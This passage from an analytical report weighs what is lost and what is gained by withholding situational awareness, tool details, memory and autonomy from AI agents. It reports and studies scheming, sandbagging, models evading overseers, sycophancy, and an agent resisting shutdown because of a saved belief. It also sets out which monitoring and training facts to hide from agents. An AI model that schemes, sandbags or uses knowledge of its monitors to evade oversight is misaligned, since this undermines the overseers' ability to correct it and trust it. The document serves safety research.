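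Safety researchers would suffer in much the same way, since nearly all of them rely on coding agents. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, several couldn't tell whether their work would trigger Fable's hidden limits, and hesitated to use the model. O'Brien has since reported that Fable ran and monitored his training experiments without trouble, but that its safeguards flagged attempts to make them more efficient, especially the analysis of records showing how the chips spend their time. He wasn't yet sure how much the switch to a weaker model hurt his work. He also found it less trouble to put up with the safeguards than to move to models whose weights anyone can download, so a restriction can annoy customers without driving them away.

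These researchers would lose more from Millidge's filter than from Fable's limits. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists only a few kinds of engineering task that Fable 5 and 5.1 pass to another model. A model that had never read any alignment research couldn't discuss an experiment on deception or criticise a proposed test, so its weaker predecessor would be a better assistant. The filter would also make the model less useful to other people, such as a civil servant who wants a summary of the debate about AI risk.

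Knowledge about the product is the easiest loss to repair. Users ask which version they have, whether the company trains on their conversations, or why the assistant has refused a request. Pretraining text is a poor source for the answers because most of it predates the product. A help page or a few lines in the developer's instructions would be a better source, whether or not that text is filtered.

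### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Laws that require people to be told when they are dealing with a machine mostly put that duty on the company and don't require the model to have self-knowledge, so withholding it usually doesn't conflict with them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The Act as passed applies this duty from August 2026. A plain label above the chat window, or a recorded sentence at the start of a phone call, should satisfy it.

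American law varies by state. California's SB 1001 forbids companies from deceiving people about whether a bot is artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Companies can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must clearly tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. New York has a similar rule, with reminders for users of any age. Ordinary software can show all these notices on a timer.

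Utah's law is harder to satisfy with a label alone, because it requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Consumers will usually ask during the conversation, where the model has to answer. The developer can state in the model's instructions that it is an AI, or have other software detect the question and give a fixed reply.

A notice outside the model saying that it is an AI would also do little good if the model itself claimed to be a nurse called Anna, and the company might then face a complaint of deception despite the notice. A developer can avoid this by letting the model know that it is an AI, and can still withhold how its overseers test it.

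## Withholding what a model knows about its tools, its surroundings and its own limits

An agent that knows it is an AI still has to find out where it is working and what it can do there. It may need today's date, the user's time zone, the location of a file, the commands it can run or the space left in its context window. It may also need to know that a task is beyond its ability. Developers supply most of this information as text in deployment, so they can withhold each piece separately. The effect of withholding a piece depends mainly on whether the agent can find it on its own.

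### What an assistant needs and what a programmer needs

Carlsmith's example is a robot butler. It has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so that it can make appointments, and what its abilities are so that it can judge which jobs it can do. Carlsmith thinks much of this also applies to an assistant that has no body and works on someone's computer, answering their email.

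Carlsmith suggests that situational awareness is less clearly necessary for coding. The same may be true of some alignment work, such as studying models' internal workings or repairing security holes. Carlsmith calls avoiding situational awareness an important path to explore, but doesn't count on it succeeding.

Cotra (2023), in the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, explained why this awareness would grow without anyone aiming for it. A model that understands its situation does better in pretraining and post-training. For example, a model that knows when its training data ended can tell a user it has no information about last week's election, which is more helpful than inventing a result. Cotra also expected developers to give their systems more and more information after training, because in most cases this would make the systems more valuable.

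These arguments are strongest for information that a task requires. A developer can give an assistant the date and guest list it needs to move a meeting without telling it which company is deploying it and why, who reads its logs, or whether the session will become training data. Withholding such facts offers limited protection, though, because a model may not need many of them to start scheming. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide to perform well now and seek power later "whoever it is" and whatever the date.

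The experiments below mostly concern tools and code. None of them withholds the date or the user's details from an office assistant, so how much the assistant would lose is a matter of judgement. Without the date, it can't book "next Thursday" unless it asks the user, which would soon become annoying, or leaves the calculation to the calendar software. The software could do this without giving the model the year.

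### Tools without instructions

In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested agents with little or no explanation of their tools. They used 150 simple problems, such as looking up the weather or calculating the area of a polygon, each with two to four tools whose names had been replaced with meaningless ones. In one version, the agent could read what each tool did but not what inputs it required. GPT-5 solved none of the problems because it kept calling the tools without inputs. The researchers then let it try the tools and had a model rewrite the descriptions based on the results, repeating this two or three times per problem. After that, GPT-5 solved 86%, compared with 95% when it had full documentation from the start.

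Trial and error helped less in chess, where the agent had to choose at each turn among four chess programs, each best at a different stage of the game. GPT-5 chose the right one 64% of the time with full descriptions and 24% without them, about what random choice would give. After practice it reached 40%. A poor choice of program may only become apparent many moves later, unlike a missing input, which causes an error immediately.

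An agent that never works out how to use a tool might as well not have it, and lacking a tool can ruin the agent's work. *SimuVerity* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build simulations of engineering systems in ten tasks that it did well with all its tools. When the researchers stopped it from running the simulations, its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88 because it could no longer check its results. Instructions for using a tool also reveal very little about training or oversight, so a developer who withheld them would lose a lot of performance and gain almost no safety.

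By contrast, hiding tools that a job doesn't need can improve the product. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with 58 tools from five services, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Anthropic's alternative is to give the model a search tool that loads the descriptions of a few relevant tools when it needs them. In one example, this cut the text in the context window before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. A common error had been choosing the wrong tool from several with similar names.

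*MCP-Persona* (2026) also found that agents did better when they saw only the tools from the services a task required. The researchers knew in advance which services those were, but a developer would have to guess and could remove a tool the task requires. Anthropic's tool search avoids that problem because the model can still look up every tool. That also means it doesn't limit which tools the model can use unless the developer removes some from the searchable list.

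### Coding agents and their repositories

Coding agents can now see far more than Carlsmith's remark about coding might suggest. They can read a project's whole repository, which holds its code and usually the history of its changes. They also run commands, and some have access to live systems. Many projects add a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

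Files like AGENTS.md, which give coding agents instructions and background on a project, do little to improve their work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by models lowered it slightly, but both differences could be due to chance. Model-written files raised running costs by 20% or more, because the agents read more files and ran more tests. The agents followed the instructions, using a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. But general overviews of a project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

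In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 real tasks, three times each, with and without context files.

| Information about the project | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 59% |
| Instruction file always in view | 56% | 57% |
| Pages the agent can look up | 56% | 53% |

Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. The study was small, and Khatri calculated that it had a more than 40% chance of missing even a difference of 30 percentage points.

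The file for one project warned that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and that warning may have saved time. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found a similar saving. Average completion time and the amount of text the agent wrote both fell by about 20%. That conflicts with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The contents of the files may explain the difference, since a warning about slow tests saves work, while an instruction to test everything adds to it.

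Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, offer a good explanation for the mixed results. They removed the file that an agent had to repair and asked the agent to write a new one. Its code passed an average of 8% of the tests when it had only the report of the fault, and 71% when it had a detailed description of the missing file. When the agent could read the original code, the description no longer helped. In their largest comparison, the agent solved 33 of 58 tasks without a description and 29 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

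Descriptions did help when they stated something the code didn't show. In one test, the agent had to extend a program that decides who gets access. A refusal was meant to override an approval of equal priority, but the existing code applied whichever rule came first. A weak model failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Withholding a project's intended rules therefore hurts an agent's work far more than withholding a summary of code it can read, which has almost no effect.

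A narrower version of Carlsmith's claim about coding holds. A coding agent needs to know a good deal about the code, the commands and the purpose of the program, but very little about itself or the company deploying it. Khatri's agents had no passwords and no connection to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, yet they passed more than half of their runs. They weren't compared with fully connected agents, so we don't know how much the missing connection affected their results. An agent that looks after a live service would need to know more, including current logs and the state of the servers.

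An agent can sometimes work out its wider situation from the code it is given. *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* gives the example of a model that knows it is editing the training code for a version of Claude that Anthropic uses internally. Leaving the company's name out of the instructions would hide very little from that agent. To hide more, the developer would have to give the job to someone else, or split it so that no single agent saw enough of the code to understand what it was for.

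### Knowing what it can't do

An agent that can estimate its chance of success can decide how long to keep trying, or when to pass a job to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives these uses as reasons for measuring the ability. So far, though, most models have little accurate self-knowledge of this kind to withhold.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

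| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models are also overconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, every model's average forecast was 13 to 40 points too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a leading model expected to settle about 54 of 87 open mathematical conjectures but settled nine. The model's estimates were still useful for choosing where to start. It settled three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80–89% chance, but only two of the 42 it gave 50–59%.

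Not all models are overconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), agents predicted the outcomes of studies they had designed. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. Another model that saw only the written plans predicted the outcomes about as well, so a developer might get similarly good forecasts from a separate system.

Models already do worse when they misjudge their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model gained a dollar for each accepted contract it completed successfully and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The tasks were chosen so that each model could do about half of them. A model that knew exactly which half would earn 50 cents per contract on average, and one that accepted everything would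 earn nothing. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious after failures and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, which increased its profit. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates of whether they would succeed, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

Better estimates of its own success would also help a misaligned model. Barkan and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it could answer correctly. Predicting which attempts were likely to fail would also help a model trying to evade its overseers. This is a safety reason not to train models to predict their own success. Withholding that training today would lose whatever improvement it might bring, which none of these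 studies measured.

A developer can replace part of this knowledge with records kept outside the model. Software could record how often an agent succeeds at each kind of job and send the difficult kinds to a person. It could also correct the agent's forecasts before anyone acts on them. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction removed nearly all of the average error. But the correction couldn't show which solutions were wrong. When one correct and one incorrect solution were picked at random, the model had given the correct one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

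Knowledge of remaining context can do harm when the model misjudges it. Developers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut work short when it estimated that space was running out. The reports don't measure how much work was lost, but they suggest withholding the running token count from the model. This should do little harm, because ordinary software can count the tokens and, when the window is nearly full, shorten the conversation or hand the job to a new session.

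### Sorting one agent's instructions

Suppose an online shop hires a company's coding agent to repair its refund program. The instructions in this table are invented.

| Line in the instructions | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You are an AI coding agent. | Keep | The agent shouldn't tell anyone it is a person. |
| You are version 7 of our model, released in October. | Leave out | The repair is the same whichever version does it. |
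| Work only in the refunds folder. | Keep | The agent needs to know where it may make changes. |
| The folder contains code, tests and settings. | Leave out | The agent can list the contents itself. |
| The full tests take 20 minutes, so run only the refund tests. | Keep | This saves time, and the agent might otherwise learn it the slow way. |
| If two rules conflict, refuse the refund. | Keep | The faulty code may not show the intended rule. |
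| You cannot reach the payment system. If you need it, stop and say so. | Keep | Otherwise the agent may report a repair that it couldn't test. |
| Today is 5 December. | Depends | The agent needs the date if refunds have a deadline. |
| The shop is trying us for a month and may choose a rival. | Leave out | This doesn't help with the repair, and suggests that behaviour matters more now than later. |
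| A second model checks your commands and reports suspicious ones. | Replace with "Ask before deleting files or using the network." | The agent needs the rule, but not the method of enforcing it. |
| We train later models on sessions that pass the tests. | Leave out | This tells the agent what training rewards. |

Most of the lines that would help a scheming model don't help with the repair, so removing them should do almost no harm, though this is an inference. Gloaguen and colleagues found that removing particular categories of content from model-written instruction files didn't change the results, but those files described software projects, not monitoring or training. Removing the lines could weaken deterrence, since an agent that knows about the second model might behave better. That deterrent wouldn't help much if the agent also knew how to avoid being reported.

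The sorting has to be repeated for each kind of job. If the shop's program sends requests to the company's model, the agent may need the version number after all. Small details can also reveal withheld information, as when a file called CLAUDE.md gives away the name of the model it is for. Projects are already moving to a neutral file name for other reasons, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* reports that only 17.1% of those adopting instruction files since May 2026 started with CLAUDE.md.

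### The push for more context, and what an agent can infer

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* argues that developers can do little about models' situational awareness outside tests and a few special cases. A model can work better when it knows more about its environment, so the incentives overwhelmingly favour giving it as much context as possible. The spread of instruction files supports the prediction that people will provide this context, but experiments with those files give much weaker evidence that it improves results.

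But customers buy partly based on what they believe is useful. A developer that banned instruction files might lose sales even if the files made no difference to the work. It would do better to leave customers' files alone and trim its own instructions, where details of monitoring and training are most likely to appear. Shorter instructions would also save it money on tokens.

A capable agent can work out much of what nobody tells it. On most computers a single command prints the date, and the latest entries in a project's history also reveal it. Cotra imagined trying to convince a model in 2025 that it was still 2023 and that it was still in training. By then the model might be in use everywhere and have visibly changed the world, and its developer would have to remove every sign of that from what the model saw. This might be possible for a model that receives only short, plain text, but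 it is much less realistic for an agent with access to a browser and someone's inbox.

Withholding information from an agent does little harm and adds little protection if the agent can easily recover it. The best candidates for withholding are facts that the agent doesn't need for its job and can't learn from its surroundings, such as which sessions people will review or how suspicious a command must be to trigger a report. The agent may still work these out if it can see how its overseers respond to what it does.

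Developers could also give a model false information, but that is riskier than leaving something out. An agent with the wrong date might accept an expired security certificate or book the wrong week. Leaving information out can also be dangerous if the agent guesses wrong. The DeepSeek model that poured the liquid in the SayDo tests did so after guessing what its testers wanted. An agent that mistakes a shop's live customer database for a practice copy might delete it, so developers should tell the agent plainly when a system is live, even though this is a fact about the wider situation.

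## Withholding memory between sessions

During a job, an agent may work out which of its sessions people review. Without persistent memory, it loses that discovery when the session ends, along with useful information such as a customer's new address or a fix that took an hour to find. Some jobs then become impossible unless the user helps, while others are unaffected. How much a product loses when memory is withheld therefore depends mostly on how much of its value comes from jobs that need information from earlier sessions.

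### Five kinds of memory

Software around the model provides most AI memory. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory*, that software has to select what to keep, store it and find the relevant parts in later sessions.

**Saved facts** are the simplest kind. A user asks the assistant to remember an allergy, and software adds a line about it to later sessions. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both do this. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's first version, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue from the user, and its notes went out of date.

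**Search over past chats** needs no cue. When a request arrives, software searches old conversations for related passages and gives the model the best matches. ChatGPT and Gemini can both draw on past chats. OpenAI has added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many conversations to keep a summary of the user up to date. For example, after a user's planned trip to Singapore, it updates the note to say the trip is in the past.

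**An agent's own notes** are files it writes for later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder where it can create, read, change and delete files. Claude Code keeps such a folder for each project and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's index at the start of a session. A note might record that one test fails at random, so that Claude doesn't waste an hour on it in the next day's session.

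**Shared memory** gives many agents the same notes. In the service described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, all of a company's agents might read one store, while separate stores for each user also accept new notes. Anthropic's "dreaming" process reviews agents' past sessions for repeated mistakes and useful methods, then updates the notes. The company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming in May as a research preview. The business software company Salesforce followed in December. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, gives the example of a customer who tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, which a marketing agent could later use.

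**Learning in the weights** would mean training the model on what happens after its release. None of the products above works this way. In 2025, readers commenting on Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (LLM AGI means human-level AI built on language models) said they had looked for signs of such training in ChatGPT. One noted that ChatGPT either recalled something from an earlier chat or didn't, which suggests search, since training would probably leave vaguer traces. Another pointed out that a personal copy of a model would tie each customer to particular machines, so the company could no longer send a request to whichever machine was free. It would also be much harder for a developer to remove one lesson from a model's weights than to delete a bad note from a file.

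### What memory adds

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports the clearest ablation. It tested agents with and without memory on short jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Half of the jobs needed a fact from an earlier session, such as the size of a refund the customer had already agreed to. In the main experiment, agents without memory completed none of these jobs, while agents with memory completed 55–100% of the simplest ones, depending on the memory system and the type of work. Agents without memory completed 83–100% of the jobs that needed no earlier facts.

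The result is zero because the researchers made sure that the fact appeared nowhere else. In the formula for the loss from a restriction, the value lost per affected use is therefore close to 100% before counting substitutes. A real customer could repeat the amount, for example, though most would dislike having to. The loss then depends mainly on the share of use affected, which the researchers chose in this case.

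The study also tested a memory system that placed full transcripts of earlier sessions in the context window, which is close to what a diligent user could do as a substitute by pasting in old conversations. Agents with transcripts got the job right 95–100% of the time when a fact had changed since they first received it. They completed only 60% of customer support jobs that combined several facts, even though every fact was in the context window. Transcripts made a simple job 2.7 times as expensive as having no memory, but it still cost only about an eighth of a cent.

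More elaborate memory doesn't always work better than transcripts. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks with an average of seven parts, and each part takes place in its own session. An agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in the next. The table shows results for a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini.

| What the model had from earlier sessions | Tasks completed, average of all areas | Long web searches completed | Average time per part |
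|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 16% | 6% | 74 seconds |
| One of five dedicated memory systems | 12–14% | 10–24% | 99–133 seconds |
| One of four ways of searching stored text | 17–20% | 4–28% | 90–107 seconds |

Dedicated memory helped with long web searches, where the transcripts became too long for the model to use well. Elsewhere it was mostly slower and no better. No agent completed any of the group travel plans. The researchers didn't test a model with no memory, so the table compares kinds of memory but doesn't measure how much memory itself helps. The results suggest that a developer could drop an elaborate memory system, let users bring their own transcripts, and lose little on jobs that are short enough.

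Those transcripts would also be safer than an agent's private notes, because the user chooses what to carry over and can read it. But an agent with access to a customer's files can write notes there even if its developer offers no memory feature, so for coding agents, withholding memory may just move the notes from the developer's storage to the customer's repository.

### The 39% figure

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that using the memory tool with context editing improved performance on an internal set of search tasks for agents by 39% over a baseline. Context editing, which deletes old tool results as the context window fills up, improved it by 29% on its own. A picture caption in Rijo's article attributes the 39% to agent memory, though the article later gives the figure for context editing alone.

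If both percentages refer to the same baseline, an agent that scored 100 with neither feature would score 129 with context editing and 139 with both. Memory would therefore add 10 points, making the score about 8% higher than with context editing alone. Anthropic gives no result for memory alone.

The test may not have involved memory between sessions. Anthropic describes the tasks as complex and multi-step but doesn't mention separate sessions, so the notes may have helped agents only within one long job. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, points out that the announcement also omits the baseline score, the sample size and the exact definition of performance. The 39% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much a rule that deletes notes when a session ends would reduce performance.

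### What companies report

Anthropic's customers report far larger gains. The online retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, at 27% lower cost, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, says it works 30% faster. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many jobs in its tests of dreaming. These are the companies' own statements in Anthropic's marketing, which doesn't explain how they made the comparisons. If an agent repeated the same avoidable mistake every session, a single note about it would produce a very large gain.

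Evidence of what customers would pay is weaker still. OpenAI writes that it applies memory to hundreds of millions of users, but many of them might use ChatGPT just as much without it. Paying subscribers got dreaming first, which could mean that OpenAI thinks memory sells subscriptions, but the company says it couldn't yet afford to run a good enough version for everyone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in its announcements how many people subscribed, stayed or left because of memory.

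### What memory takes away

Memory can also make an assistant worse, so a fair estimate of what is lost by withholding it has to subtract that harm. In one example from OpenAI, a user who has returned to California from Singapore asks for takeaway places that are still open, and the assistant recommends places in Singapore, where it is five in the morning.

Mishra and Mishra measured how often agents go wrong when a fact has changed. Agents whose memory searched old records succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of work, because the search returned old and new values side by side. Systems that replaced the old value, or rewrote a summary after each session, succeeded 70% to 100% of the time. In one set of tests with search-based memory, agents saw the correct new value 55 times but acted on it only 30 times. The researchers also planted outdated records in customer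 support jobs at two different rates. At the higher rate, success fell by 25 percentage points for a system that combined stored facts with search. The declines for other systems could have been due to chance.

Memory also makes models more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using artificial conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine or morality. Sycophancy rose in every case, by up to 40% compared with models that had the full conversation in the context window. The memory systems tended to save short extracts of what the user had said and lose the part of the conversation that corrected it. Three small changes to a memory system greatly reduced the problem without making the system worse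 at recalling facts, so much of this harm comes from poor design.

The effect also depends on the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles.

Newer tests look for related problems. *PersistBench* (2026) stores plainly false beliefs about a subject and then gives the model an objective question. *OP-Bench* (2026) checks for excessive personalization, including whether an assistant will confirm a memory that it never stored. The 1,600 tasks in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) cover the whole process, from an agent accepting a user's claim and writing it down to relying on the note in a later chat where it can no longer see the original conversation.

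The privacy risk of memory is obvious but hard to quantify. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) suggests asking a chatbot what it remembers, which may include a user's job, their children's names and a worry they typed in the middle of the night. Such a profile collects details scattered across hundreds of chats, so one leak exposes more. Withholding memory would remove the profile, but the company might still keep the chats.

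Storage and computing cost little per job. In Mishra and Mishra's simplest customer support jobs, a store of facts raised the average cost from $0.00046 to $0.00066, or an extra $200,000 for a billion jobs. But those jobs were short and used a small model. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for dreaming to about a fifth before it could offer dreaming to free users.

### Memory as a reason to stay

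An assistant that has learned someone's work and habits is harder to leave, because a new one has to learn them from scratch. Tech and Social Cohesion compares this to social media, where people stayed because leaving meant losing their contacts and a feed that suited them. Import tools make switching easier. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple once a user knows where to look.

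| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February–September 2024 | OpenAI | Tests memory in ChatGPT, then extends it to free and paying users |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lets ChatGPT draw on all past conversations |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Announces the memory tool for developers who build agents |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Launches dreaming for agents as a research preview |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | Introduces a new memory system based on dreaming |
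| By July 2026 | Anthropic | Lets people bring what ChatGPT knows about them to Claude |
| By September 2026 | Google | Lets people import memories from other chatbots into Gemini |

In November, Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting Gemini's ability to import summaries and whole chat histories from rival apps. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted a substantial impact for advertisers. If that is right, memory may be worth money to a company even when users wouldn't pay for it.

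OpenAI had a lead in memory. When it expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, a reader of Herd's essay remarked that few rivals had attempted much personalization. By November 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had memory, and Google and Anthropic let users import what they had built up in other assistants. The later companies probably lost some users who had grown used to ChatGPT, but the announcements don't show how many. A later comment on the same essay saw no clear, large benefit from ChatGPT's expanded memory, and the late adopters don't appear to have lost anything permanently.

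While a developer withholds memory, its customers can take their chat histories to a rival whose import tool turns them into memories, and they have no stored profile to lose by leaving. Once the restriction ends, the developer can import what those customers have since built up elsewhere. A delay of some months is therefore less damaging than it would have been in 2024, as long as rivals keep letting people export their data.

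### Teaching agents, and shaping their memory early

Herd expects developers to give agents memory because it makes them much easier to teach. The essay compares an agent without memory to an office worker who can't form new ones. Such a worker can follow written instructions, but someone has to write down every exception. An ordinary worker needs to be told only once that people often reverse two fields on a form. Memory also saves an agent from having to solve the same problem twice, or from failing the second time.

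Companies have built products for shared memory, as predicted, but the size of the benefit is less certain. In Arman and Molybog's tests, written guidance helped coding agents mainly when it stated something the code didn't show. Herd's argument is therefore strongest for corrections and exceptions, which an agent can't find by looking around.

Herd's main concern is that the same learning could change how an agent behaves towards people, even though its weights stay fixed. If an agent concluded that AIs are a kind of person and saved that belief, it might apply a rule against harming people to AIs and resist being switched off. Unlike scheming, this doesn't require the model to start with a bad goal. Herd would like to prevent such learning but thinks it would be hard to separate from the useful kind. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotes about odd chatbot behaviour, and Herd suggests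 testing the idea with simple agents in text-based worlds.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes acting before the technology matures. Episodic memory is a record of particular events in which the agent took part. DeChant worries that it will help agents deceive people, retain knowledge they shouldn't have, and become more aware of their situation. It could also make them less predictable. But DeChant doesn't ask for a ban, since the same records could help people monitor agents and explain what they did. The paper proposes four principles:

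1. Users can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add or delete memories.
3. Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. Agents can't edit the memories.

Current products partly meet the first three principles. ChatGPT and Claude let users read and correct a summary, and developers can export the files in Claude Managed Agents. The memory tool breaks the fourth principle, because Claude can change and delete its own notes.

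Agents did badly when old and new facts were stored together. In Mishra and Mishra's study, a separate small model updated the facts and summaries instead of the agents, and those systems handled changes well. A developer following the fourth principle might avoid the problem in the same way, by having a separate model make the updates while keeping every earlier version and stopping the agent from editing anything.

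Recording who approved each note might even help. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 full transcripts, it completed only 75% of customer support jobs with changed facts, while the other models completed all of them. It quoted the new refund correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages to the customer. That caution was sensible, and a note showing a supervisor's approval could provide the missing confirmation.

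### What partial limits would cost

Suppose tasks that need information from earlier sessions make up 10% of a product's value and are worthless without it. If pasting in old text recovers 60% of the loss, withholding memory completely reduces the product's value by 4%. The table compares this with five partial limits. All the numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit from fewer mistakes.

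| Limit | Share of value affected | Share recovered by substitutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Notes the user can read and edit | 0% | – | About 0% |
| Separate memory for each project | 2% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Notes that expire after 90 days | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Memory off by default | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| No sharing between agents | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

**Readable notes** take nothing away from the user, so the main cost is building the display. They protect only if somebody reads them. A person can check a page about their hobbies, but won't read thousands of notes from a company's agents. Developers who use Anthropic's dreaming can choose to review changes before they take effect, which protects better but takes staff time.

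Claude already keeps **separate memory for each project**, which suggests that a company can offer this and stay competitive. The separation keeps what a model notices about monitoring in one project from reaching the next. Users have to repeat facts that matter in every project, such as an allergy, unless they put them in a short general profile.

**Expiry dates** are a crude way to remove outdated notes, because an allergy lasts for life while a hotel address is useless the day after checkout. Amazon's memory service for agents keeps raw conversations for 30 days by default, but builds longer-lasting memories from them. Replacing a fact when it changes does more for accuracy, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests this with questions that require a system to ignore notes that are no longer valid. For safety, expiry limits how long a plan or a strange belief can last, unless the agent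 copies it into a new note. A developer could also delete notes at the end of each job, which would still let an agent use them after restarting with an empty context window partway through.

**Keeping memory off by default** most harms people who would benefit from it but never find the setting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already have a temporary mode that neither reads nor saves memories, so switching the default to off would need little engineering. The assistant could offer to turn memory on when someone explains the same thing for the second time. That might restore much of the lost benefit, but many people would accept, so it would also remove much of the protection.

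**A ban on sharing between agents** has almost no downside for a personal assistant that serves one user, but it wastes time at a company with many agents. If twenty agents each lose ten minutes discovering the same fault, the company loses 200 minutes instead of ten. Instead of a ban, a person could approve the most useful lessons and put them in a store that agents can read but not change. That person would have a chance to catch one agent's false belief before it reached the other nineteen.

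## Limiting how long a model works on its own

If a developer stops an agent after half an hour, the job can still continue, because the agent can leave notes for a new session to pick up from. How much is lost to the limit depends on how much valuable work would have run past it and how well that work can be split across sessions.

### How long agents run

Most agents finish, or pause for a person, long before any plausible limit. Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median has stayed close to 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned to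 more tightly defined tasks after the holidays.

The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

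Users also give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Part of the increase may come from users who dislike the default setting, which requires them to approve every action. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action.

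Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that sells productivity measurement to software teams, reports that the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code was 94 minutes in the spring of 2026. The two companies studied different users and defined a turn differently, so their figures don't show that long runs doubled in length after January. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes when the model came out, then settled near 90, within the range of the model before it.

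Anthropic's figures exclude runs that no person is following at a keyboard, such as those another program starts overnight. These runs are probably among the longest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, also excludes them and describes them as a substantial share of activity.

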